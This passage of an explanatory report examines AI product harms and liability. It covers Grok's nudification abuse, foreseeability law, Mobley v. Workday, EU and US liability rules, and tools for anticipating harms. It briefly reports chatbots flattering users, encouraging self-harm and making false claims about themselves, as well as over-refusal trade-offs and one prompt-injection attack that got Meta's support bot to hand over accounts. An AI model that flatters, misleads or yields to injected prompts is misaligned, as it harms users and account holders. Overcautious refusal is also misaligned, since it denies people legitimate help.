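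The second premise is true but doesn't show that products are neutral. Two products can have the same possible uses and still differ in how often people choose the bad ones, because design affects what is easy, normal and rewarding. People could make fake nudes with photo editors long before Grok, but it took skill and time, and they had to find somewhere to show the picture. On X, the target's photograph, the editing tool and the audience were in the same place.

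Defaults matter for the same reason. Grok posted its image edits publicly by default, so users could humiliate someone without taking an extra step. Sending the edits privately to the user would have done less damage without changing Grok's ability to make images.

Marketing can also encourage misuse. Vergnolle points to a press release that promoted a "spicy mode" in Grok's video tool as expanding creative freedom. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. According to the *New York Times*, Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. X had also made image editing easier in late December, so the posts may not explain the whole rise. Still, a product is hard to describe as neutral when its owner advertises the kind of picture that people then make of others without their consent.

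The third premise is right that the users are responsible, which few people deny. They chose to humiliate real people, and nothing about Grok's design excuses them. But the neutrality argument's conclusion follows only if responsibility belongs to a single party, and it usually doesn't. A hotel that leaves room keys on an unattended counter shares the blame for a burglary, though the burglar is no less guilty.

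Makers of general-purpose tools have a better defence than claiming the tools are neutral. Such tools have so many legitimate uses that no provider can foresee every bad one, and any rule strict enough to stop the bad ones will also stop many good ones. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it. A chatbot that refused to discuss fraud would also turn away the people trying to identify it. Similarly, voice cloning can help a fraudster impersonate a relative, but it can also let a politician address voters in their own languages.

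The arithmetic can favour this defence strongly. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 95 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others. For every million requests:

malicious requests blocked = 100 × 0.95 = 95

legitimate requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The filter blocks about 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That may be worthwhile if the harm is grave, but it would not be for minor harms.

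Now suppose that 40 per cent of requests are malicious. The same filter blocks 380,000 malicious requests and 6,000 legitimate ones, so it now blocks about 63 malicious requests for every legitimate one. Nobody knows the true share for Grok in early January, because not every sexualised image was abusive. But a request to undress a stranger in a photograph has almost no legitimate purpose, so a rule against such requests would hardly inconvenience honest users. The maker of a broad tool can use this defence against a demand to prevent all misuse, but not to excuse a failure to prevent one obvious kind that it could block with so little inconvenience.

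The new EU ban broadly follows this reasoning. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it applies to systems whose purpose is to make such images and to systems that providers sell without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A general image editor can therefore stay on the market if its provider takes reasonable precautions.

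Such a rule is hardest to apply to open models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to run or change. These developers cannot close an abuser's account, and others can remove the safeguards they built in. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, supported a ban but asked lawmakers to limit it to systems without adequate safeguards, to spare legitimate uses and avoid endangering open-source development. It is still unclear which safeguards would count as adequate when a developer loses control of the model on release. X did not face this difficulty, since it ran Grok on its own platform and could change the product at any time.

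## Which harms are foreseeable and who answers for them

X had good reason to expect the abuse of Grok, but other harms are harder to foresee. This matters because a company is generally liable in negligence only for the kinds of harm it could reasonably have foreseen. Several companies usually contribute to an AI product, and each can argue that another was better placed to prevent the harm.

### Foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseeable harms

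A harm is foreseen if someone at the company actually expected it. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" in its January 2026 annual report. In April, hackers used text prompts to make Meta's support chatbot hand over Instagram accounts. The warning was too general to show that anyone expected that particular attack, but it shows that Meta knew attacks of this kind could happen.

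A harm is foreseeable if a careful team could have expected it from what people knew at the time, whether or not anyone did. For example, a careful team would have considered how people would abuse Grok, even if X never did.

A harm is unforeseeable if even a careful team with reasonable time and money would have missed it. Clear examples are hard to find, partly because whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. In the office shop experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone familiar with language models could have predicted that Claude would sometimes make false claims about itself, though nobody could have predicted the details of this one.

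To decide liability, British courts have asked whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A lamp fell in, and the explosion burned an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords held the Post Office responsible because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour and welding sparks ignited it. The ship's charterers were not liable for the fire, because the trial judge had found that they could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water.

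A provider that should expect its chatbot to encourage some distressed people to harm themselves can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted the exact conversation. But a description of the harm can also be too broad. "The product might give bad advice" is true of every chatbot and doesn't help a team decide what to fix.

### What makes a harm foreseeable

Earlier incidents are the most obvious evidence that a harm was foreseeable. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because it had started producing Nazi propaganda, and later chatbots from other companies made factual errors. Krook argues that this record makes such problems foreseeable whenever a company launches a new chatbot. The argument is weaker the less a new harm resembles the earlier ones. Tay gave other companies reason to expect offensive output, but little reason to expect that users would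 become emotionally dependent.

Known human behaviour is better evidence of that danger. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built Eliza, a simple program that rephrased people's statements as questions. Krook quotes him as saying he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. Companies that now sell chatbots with names, faces and personalities have had decades to learn from this.

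Warnings from staff or outsiders are also evidence that a harm was foreseeable, especially if they identify how it would happen. OpenAI's testers thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, which was a reason to investigate but not a prediction of what followed. A company that ignores the possibility of harm altogether is in a weaker position. Rite Aid never tested the accuracy of its face-recognition system, so it could hardly claim not to know that the system made false matches.

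All this evidence looks stronger after something has gone wrong. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. They told another group that the city had not paid for the precaution and a flood had followed. Most of that group judged the city's decision negligent.

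Internal warnings can mislead in the same way. Suppose staff raise 200 concerns before a launch and two come true. A lawyer who later finds those two warnings can make the company look reckless, although its managers had no easy way to tell them from the other 198. Thousands of incidents are on record, so people can also easily find an earlier one that resembles almost any new harm. A fair judgement therefore requires all the warnings and the reasons managers gave at the time for acting on some and not others.

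It also needs the cost of prevention. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent a $500 million loss. If the loss has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is $5 million and the company should buy the safeguard. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is only $500,000. Hindsight distorts this calculation because people who know the harm happened tend to overestimate how likely it was. The calculation also requires putting a price on losses such as a death, which many people find objectionable.

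### How each party can point to another

| Party | What it controls | What it can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training and general safeguards | It cannot know every product that others build on its model |
| Provider | The product's design, defaults and instructions | Its customers choose the settings and make the decisions |
| Deployer | Whether and how to use the product, and who checks it | It cannot inspect the model or see how the provider tested it |
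| User | Individual requests, and what to do with the answers | The product made the harmful use easy or gave no warning |

Each of these arguments can be partly true, and together they can leave an affected person with nobody to complain to. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. They argue that rules requiring providers to pass information along do not solve it, and that AI agents widen the gaps in what each company knows.

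A sensible way to divide responsibility is by what each party knew and could have changed. FoloToy chose to sell its bear to small children and could have tested it for sexual content. OpenAI had less control over the toy but could have asked FoloToy what it was building, so the two companies can both be at fault. A parent who bought the bear could do little except take it away.

### Mobley v. Workday

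*Mobley v. Workday* is the most closely watched American test of who is liable when hiring software discriminates. The rulings so far cover which claims can continue and what evidence the applicants can obtain, but no court has found that Workday's products discriminate.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, according to HR Dive. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's screening tools, and that every one rejected him. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests nobody had read his application.

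A run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself. If each application had a 2 per cent chance of success, an applicant would fail 100 times in a row about 13 per cent of the time. If bias halved that chance to 1 per cent, this would happen about 37 per cent of the time. The run makes bias somewhat more likely, but only data on many applicants could establish it.

Workday argued that US employment discrimination law did not apply to a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. The plaintiff, Mobley, plausibly alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of their job to Workday, deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance. If he can prove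 this, Workday may be liable as their agent, even though software performs the task instead of a person.

Lin used a hypothetical case to explain why it matters whether the law treats a vendor as an employer's agent. The vendor sells employers a tool that it knows screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know this and don't intend to discriminate, so unless the vendor counts as their agent, it seems that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

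The theory would be weaker against a vendor whose software mechanically applies an employer's own criteria, which Lin distinguished from software that takes part in decisions. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims go ahead.

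In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the test at this stage is close to plausibility and that certification only gives applicants notice of the case. When Workday suggested the group might include hundreds of millions of people, Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the suit.

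The applicants then had trouble getting evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 on what Workday had to hand over. Workday says publicly that it tests its products for bias, but a magistrate judge ruled that the test data were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected them to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no right to obtain them on demand. Some of those customers had told the applicants to get the records from Workday.

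Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies run bias tests under their lawyers' direction to keep the results confidential. Confidentiality may encourage companies to test, because the results are less likely to be used against them, but it also makes it harder for a rejected applicant to show what a company knew.

On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on a new version of the complaint, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, go through claim by claim:

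- Applicants outside California can sue under the state's discrimination law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools there. Under that law Workday would answer for its own conduct, and its liability would not depend on an employer's.
- One applicant can argue that the software used signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability.
- Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. The applicants had added both without permission, so she did not decide whether either was right.

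Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

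More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to reject nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says applicants report the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

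If the comparison between employers is sound, it suggests that something other than the software explains many of the rejections. But it relies on reports from the rejected applicants. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employers. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained do not include it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

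### Foreseeable misuse and defective products in EU law

The EU's AI Act gives providers most of the duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring software. Article 9 requires them to assess a system's risks in both its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, and can use warnings and training for the risks that remain. A provider of police face-recognition software, for example, could not rely on warnings where a better design was feasible.

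Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and use suitable input data. Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that a provider is responsible only for uses it can reasonably foresee. A deployer who substantially modifies a system takes over the provider's duties.

These rules do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start most of them in August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that it has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 9 also does not cover most general-purpose chatbots, because they are not high-risk systems. The makers of the most capable models can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which Gardhouse and colleagues find much more demanding about malicious misuse than the Act.

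The AI Act provides for fines but does not give injured people a right to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives them that right, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a company that supplies a defective model for a talking toy could be liable along with the toymaker.

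Under the directive, courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it is defective, so a manufacturer may be liable even if someone ignored the instructions. The manufacturer has a defence if it can show that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is much harder than showing that a careful team missed it. Member states can restrict this defence.

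The directive also addresses the difficulty the applicants faced in *Mobley*. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right.

But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not create a claim under it, so people who suffer them, such as a rejected job applicant, must rely on other laws.

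### Whether a chatbot is a product in US law

Whether a chatbot is legally a product is still an open question in the United States. If it is, people it injures can sue over a defective design. If it is a service or a source of ideas, they usually have to prove negligence, and free-speech arguments may carry more weight.

Older rulings favour the companies. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopaedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it, though it suggested that software that fails to work might be a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over her son's murder by a man whom a court had released after using a risk-scoring algorithm. Another federal appeals court ruled that the algorithm was not a product under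 New Jersey law, partly because it provided information and recommendations.

In May 2025, the court in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI treated the app as a product where her claims concerned design defects, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations. It also let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction between design and expression.

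The distinction works well for missing age checks or parental controls, because a company can add them without changing what the chatbot says. It is harder to apply to sycophancy. A reply that praises a dangerous plan expresses an idea, but the tendency to give such replies comes from how the company trained the model. A court could treat that tendency as a design defect without holding the company responsible for each sentence. The San Francisco cases against OpenAI may test this argument.

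### What companies tell their investors

Publicly traded American companies must report material risks to investors, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used these reports to examine which harms companies disclose. They took 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, and sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types.

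For 950 of the incidents (50%), the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. It disclosed the risk both times for 845, only afterwards for 99, and only beforehand for 7. The share disclosed differs greatly by type of harm.

| Kind of harm | Share of incidents whose risk type the company disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security holes | 67% |
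| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 58% |
| Discrimination, privacy, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 36–45%, depending on the type |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to public knowledge | 2% |

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance alone, 29 per cent of social system harms would have matched an earlier disclosure, but only 1 per cent did.

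Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to who can make a company pay. A crash caused by faulty driver assistance can lead to recalls and lost sales. Someone who suffers discrimination can sue, though often with difficulty. When a change to a search engine cuts the audience of independent news outlets, the public also loses, but no individual has an obvious claim. The results for fraud also fit this explanation, because scammers who put deepfake advertisements on Facebook harm their victims much more than they harm Meta.

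The pattern is consistent with companies paying most attention to harms that cost them money, but does not prove that they do. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost. Filings are also a poor guide to what companies privately foresee. A company may expect a harm and leave it out because it is too small to matter to investors, which is likely at a firm the size of Alphabet. Another may include a general warning about AI errors without having considered any particular product. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

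Companies have become more forthcoming about risks. The share of incidents whose risk type they never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it was still 96 per cent from 2024 onwards. Only 1 per cent of incidents led to a revision that mentioned specific details, such as the product or the harm.

### Should providers pay for the harm?

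Liability would make companies pay for some of the harms they could prevent. Providers are often best placed to prevent them. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If one of its features did disadvantage older applicants, Workday could correct it once, whereas each customer would have to discover the problem separately and might lack the data to do so.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to legal pressure. Facebook shut down its face-recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, so it is hard to isolate the effect of liability.

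The main worry is that liability deters useful products. A company pays for all the harm but usually keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot creates benefits worth $100 million, of which its provider keeps $10 million as profit, and causes $20 million of harm:

net benefit to society = 100 − 20 = $80 million

provider's result with full liability = 10 − 20 = −$10 million

The provider would withdraw a product that does far more good than harm. Another product might create $12 million of benefits, including $10 million for its provider, and cause $30 million of harm. Without liability, the provider would launch it, although society would lose $18 million.

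The provider of the medical chatbot might be able to raise its price, since users gain so much from it. But patients who most need free advice might then lose access. Providers may also make their products refuse difficult conversations more often.

The worry that lawsuits will discourage companies from offering products is realistic. In the 1980s, lawsuits led several American manufacturers to stop making vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. AI companies have so far kept launching chatbots despite dozens of lawsuits, but small companies may be more cautious, and there is no record of the products that companies never launched.

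Limiting liability to foreseeable kinds of harm that a provider could have prevented at reasonable cost would answer much of this objection. Providers would not have to anticipate every strange conversation, and X would face little risk of liability if it had blocked requests to undress strangers. The rule should also apply to deployers. Otherwise, an employer could buy a tool, ignore its results and leave the vendor to pay.

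This limit leaves some injured people without compensation, even though an unforeseeable harm is just as serious for the person who suffers it. Making the provider pay for such harms would do little to improve the product in advance, but it could still be fairer, because a large company can insure itself and spread the cost over millions of customers.

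## What design teams foresee, what they miss and whether software helps

A team can fail to prevent a harm because nobody imagined it, because somebody did but lacked the time or authority to act, or because everyone thought it was someone else's job. OpenAI, for example, had discussed the risk of sycophancy before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but had no launch test for it. A longer list of possible harms would not have helped much, since the company already knew about this risk.

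Several research groups have built software that suggests to designers of AI products what harms those products might cause. In trials, people who used the software usually named more harms than people who didn't. But the trials measured lists, plans and opinions, not whether the resulting products harmed fewer people.

### What developers write about their models

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model to describe its purpose, performance and limits. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models.

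Of the cards, 64,116 (14 per cent) had a section on risks, limitations, misuse or a similar subject, and 96 per cent of these sections were exact copies of others. In 52,983 cases, the developer had left in the template's request for details. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of the total, named any risk.

A developer who slightly adapts someone else's model may reasonably copy the original warnings, and Rao and colleagues suspect that this is common. But even a small change can create new risks, for instance by weakening a safeguard.

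Readers can't tell why a developer left a section of the card empty. A hobbyist might never have considered harm, an engineer might have had a deadline, and a researcher might expect product companies to worry about it.

Model cards also describe models rather than finished products. A company that puts a speech model in a talking toy may have considered the risks to children in unpublished documents. The cards are therefore better evidence of what model developers disclose than of what product teams foresee.

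### Foreseen risks and recorded harms

Rao and colleagues compared the 37,401 mentions of risk in the cards with the MIT AI Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database. The repository lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, most of them by researchers. The database held 869 incidents at the time. The table shows the breakdown of each source by the same categories.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
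|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content, plus system failures and limitations | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first row combines two categories. Discrimination and toxic content make up 44 per cent of developers' mentions and 27 per cent of incidents, while system failures and limitations make up 37 per cent of mentions and 24 per cent of incidents. Developers wrote mostly about faults they could observe in a model, such as errors on long texts. The two categories account for about half of the incidents, so these concerns are real.

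Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15 per cent of incidents. Rao and colleagues think developers and researchers neglect such harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour. A developer can test whether a video model draws hands correctly, but can't learn from testing the model who will use it to deceive people or whom they will target.

The warnings that do exist are often too vague to help. One text-to-video model's card lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". That covers many kinds of harm, including the fake videos scammers have used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. A more useful warning would describe who might impersonate whom, and through which product feature. Some developers may have thought of fraud but left it out because they consider the fraudster, or whoever builds the product, responsible for it.

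The gap between developers and incidents is large, but the gap between researchers and incidents (17 against 22 per cent) may exist partly because people categorised the researchers' risks, whereas GPT-4o categorised the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' list, it classed 32 risks (about 3 per cent of the list) as malicious use that people had put in other categories.

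The percentages also can't show that researchers worry too much about social and economic harm, since incident records tend to miss slow harms.

### Obstacles inside companies

For a study published in 2019, Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed 267 more. Some interviewees said their teams had learned of serious fairness problems only from customers' complaints or the press. Many companies have since introduced formal procedures for considering harm, but staff can follow them without much thought.

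For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that already had templates, workflows and training for responsible AI (RAI). In the project meetings they attended, RAI came up once, in passing. One data scientist completing a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and filled in only the part about data sources that she needed for her own task. Another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. Many of the organisation's staff thought the guidance had little to do with their work.

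Developers who take risks seriously face other obstacles. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, all of whom had worked on reducing risks. Each developer ranked five risks and explained the order. They prioritized risks that threatened the product's success, such as unreliability, loss of users or legal violations. One developer ranked the risk of an agent exploiting its users' trust low because the team planned to deal with it much later.

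The interviews also covered what kept developers from reducing risks.

| Obstacle | Developers who described it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards add engineering work | 22 |
| The risk belongs to another team, or falls outside the developer's role | 15 |
| Safeguards make the agent less useful | 12 |
| Other business goals come first | 10 |
| There is too little time | 9 |

One developer knew that a tool their agent relied on had a security hole, but the team that owned the tool did not consider it a priority, so the developer's own team had to work around it. Another developer, asked about regulation, said it was "not really my concern". A program that suggested more risks would not have helped either of them much, because the first lacked the authority to get the hole fixed and the second saw regulation as someone else's job.

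Safeguards can also make an agent less attractive to users. An agent that asks permission before it deletes anything is safer, but its user has to keep watching it. Many developers reduced risk by restricting the tools an agent could use or the tasks it could attempt, and some worried that customers would find the agent less valuable.

The developers paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses. Lee and colleagues caution that they may have been aware of these effects but seen no way to act on them within a single product. The counts in the table are minimums because they include only developers who raised an obstacle in conversation. The 26 who didn't mention a lack of time may still have been short of it. Because all 35 developers worked for one company and had experience with risks, they were probably more aware of risks than most developers.

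### How software suggests harms

Software can suggest harms by retrieving similar incidents from a database or by having a language model generate possible harms. Farsight, developed at Google (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), does both. It runs inside the tool where developers write prompts, the instructions given to a language model.

If a teacher is building a program that comments on pupils' essays, Farsight uses an embedding model to compare the teacher's prompt with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database. A warning symbol becomes more prominent as more reports resemble the prompt, and the teacher can open the most similar ones.

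A language model then generates a tree that starts with possible uses of the program, including high-stakes uses and misuse, and branches into the people each use could affect and how it could harm them. One branch might start with teachers using the program to give feedback, lead to their pupils, and end with those pupils no longer feeling that anyone is responding to them personally. The teacher can edit or delete any suggestion and add others.

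Other tools focus on one of these methods. AHA!, a 2023 program described by Rao and colleagues, presents short scenarios and has a language model or paid volunteers describe the harm in each. BLIP extracts accounts of undesirable consequences from online articles.

Retrieved incidents are real but may have little to do with the product, while generated harms fit it more closely but can be far-fetched. One harm Farsight generated for a mathematics tutor was that scammers might use it to explain complex investment schemes to their victims.

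Retrieving past reports could remind developers of fraud, which model cards often omit. It is less likely to turn up harms that rarely reach the news, such as slow emotional dependence. Farsight's warning symbol has the same weakness because it measures how closely a product resembles past reports rather than how dangerous it is. A harmful product unlike anything in the database could get a low warning.

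### The Farsight trial

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant first listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then considered a program that detects toxic language, using one of three aids: Farsight, a version without the interactive tree (Farsight Lite), or a written guide that combined existing advice from Microsoft with a list of harm types. Finally, they listed harms of an article summariser, again without help.

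| Aid used in the middle task | Participants | Average change in harms named without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

The employees were in six groups of seven because some also tried a second aid, on a mathematics tutor. With either version of Farsight, they produced about four more harms than with the guide. That total included harms that the software wrote and participants merely accepted, so it is weaker evidence that people thought of more harms than the lists they wrote unaided. They wrote the final unaided list immediately after using the aid, so the trial doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

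Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom wrote the paper, then rated how likely and severe the harms were, without knowing which aid had produced them. The ratings did not differ significantly between the aids in statistical tests. But the raters agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage journalists' reputations, and three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real difference in quality, so they don't show that the extra harms were as important as the others.

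The trial did find that participants thought differently after using Farsight. Most had started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who might use the product, and considered people who would be affected without using it.

Several participants also complained that Farsight offered no remedies. One said that learning about misuse they could not prevent made them anxious.

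### RiskLens and the model that judged it

RiskLens aims to retrieve more useful incidents than a comparison of texts would. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, used GPT-4o to describe products and incidents by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The software then scores how relevant each past incident is to a new product:

relevance = σ(b + w₁m₁ + … + w₈m₈ + 0.503 × text similarity)

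Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on a feature and 0 if they don't. Each w is the weight of that feature, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Technology type has the largest weight (1.178), followed by field of use (1.058). For a digital wallet, RiskLens retrieved a case in which users of a Character.AI chatbot could see other people's private conversations. Text comparison alone retrieved a dispute about the data used to train an image generator, which is less relevant to a wallet.

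Tang and colleagues tested the two methods on 50 products and used GPT-4o to compare their recommendations in 246 pairs. GPT-4o chose RiskLens's incident in 212 pairs, or 86.2 per cent. But the researchers had also trained RiskLens on GPT-4o's relevance scores for 50,000 pairs of products and incidents, so the test partly measured how well RiskLens had learned to match GPT-4o's ratings.

As a check, one of the authors judged 50 of the pairs, a second author verified the judgments, and they agreed with GPT-4o 86 per cent of the time. If disagreements were equally common whichever incident GPT-4o preferred, the author would have chosen RiskLens in about three-quarters of all pairs:

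0.862 × 0.86 + 0.138 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76

RiskLens probably finds more relevant incidents than text comparison, but its advantage is likely to be smaller than the headline figure. A later version won 91.4 per cent of comparisons, which isn't clear evidence of improvement because Tang and colleagues had changed both the software and the judging criteria.

In a study of RiskLens, 21 people with AI experience drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including clarity and completeness. The study had no control group or independent ratings, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from RiskLens and how much from spending more time on the plan. One participant said the incident reports made it possible to justify a rating that had begun as a gut feeling.

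### AI help for teams

People usually design products in teams, which may behave differently from individuals. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, held ten workshops with 54 participants. Some teams considered a companion chatbot and others a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams could use an AI assistant that gave hints, suggested and grouped ideas, and retrieved past incidents. The table shows how many ideas the teams produced.

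| Ideas | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Remedies | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI named more than twice as many benefits but only a fifth more risks. For the kidney system, the main difference was in remedies. The chatbot totals come from three teams with AI and three without, and the kidney system totals from two of each, so one unusually talkative team could account for much of any difference.

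Lawyers and AI engineers recruited online rated the ideas. They rated the chatbot risks from teams that used AI as more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe, but no more novel. They found few differences for the kidney system. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when a team knows enough about a subject to build on its suggestions. The raters were not chosen for medical expertise, so they may have missed differences that a transplant surgeon would notice.

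After the chatbot workshops, participants who had used AI felt less anxious and more confident. They were also more willing than the other participants to recommend the chatbot to a friend (2.74 versus 1.97 out of 5), although their teams had found more risks. The remedies they had found may have reassured them. But nobody had built or tested those remedies, so a product team that felt the same way might launch too soon.

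### From longer lists to fewer harms

A longer list protects people only if the team acts on it and its remedies work. Suppose a team names 40 per cent of the serious harms its product would cause, acts on a quarter of those, and finds a remedy that works half the time:

share of harms prevented = 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 5%

If software raises the share of harms the team names to 60 per cent, the team prevents 7.5 per cent of all harms. If managers instead give the team enough time and authority to act on half the harms it already names, it prevents 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the obstacles that Lee and colleagues describe suggest that action is often the weaker step. A longer list could weaken it further if the team spreads the same few hours over more problems.

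Measuring the whole process would require giving the software to some product teams and not others, then following both groups' products after launch. Serious harms may be rare, so such a trial would need many products. A smaller trial could at least count how many harms each team addressed before launch. None of the trials of Farsight, RiskLens or the brainstorming assistant did this.

Software may have some effect on staff who think harm is not their concern. Nahar and colleagues used a language model to write stories about how a person's own product could cause unexpected harm. In one, a maintenance program delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and a disabled employee is trapped for hours. In a trial with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms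 as those who read plainer ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm.

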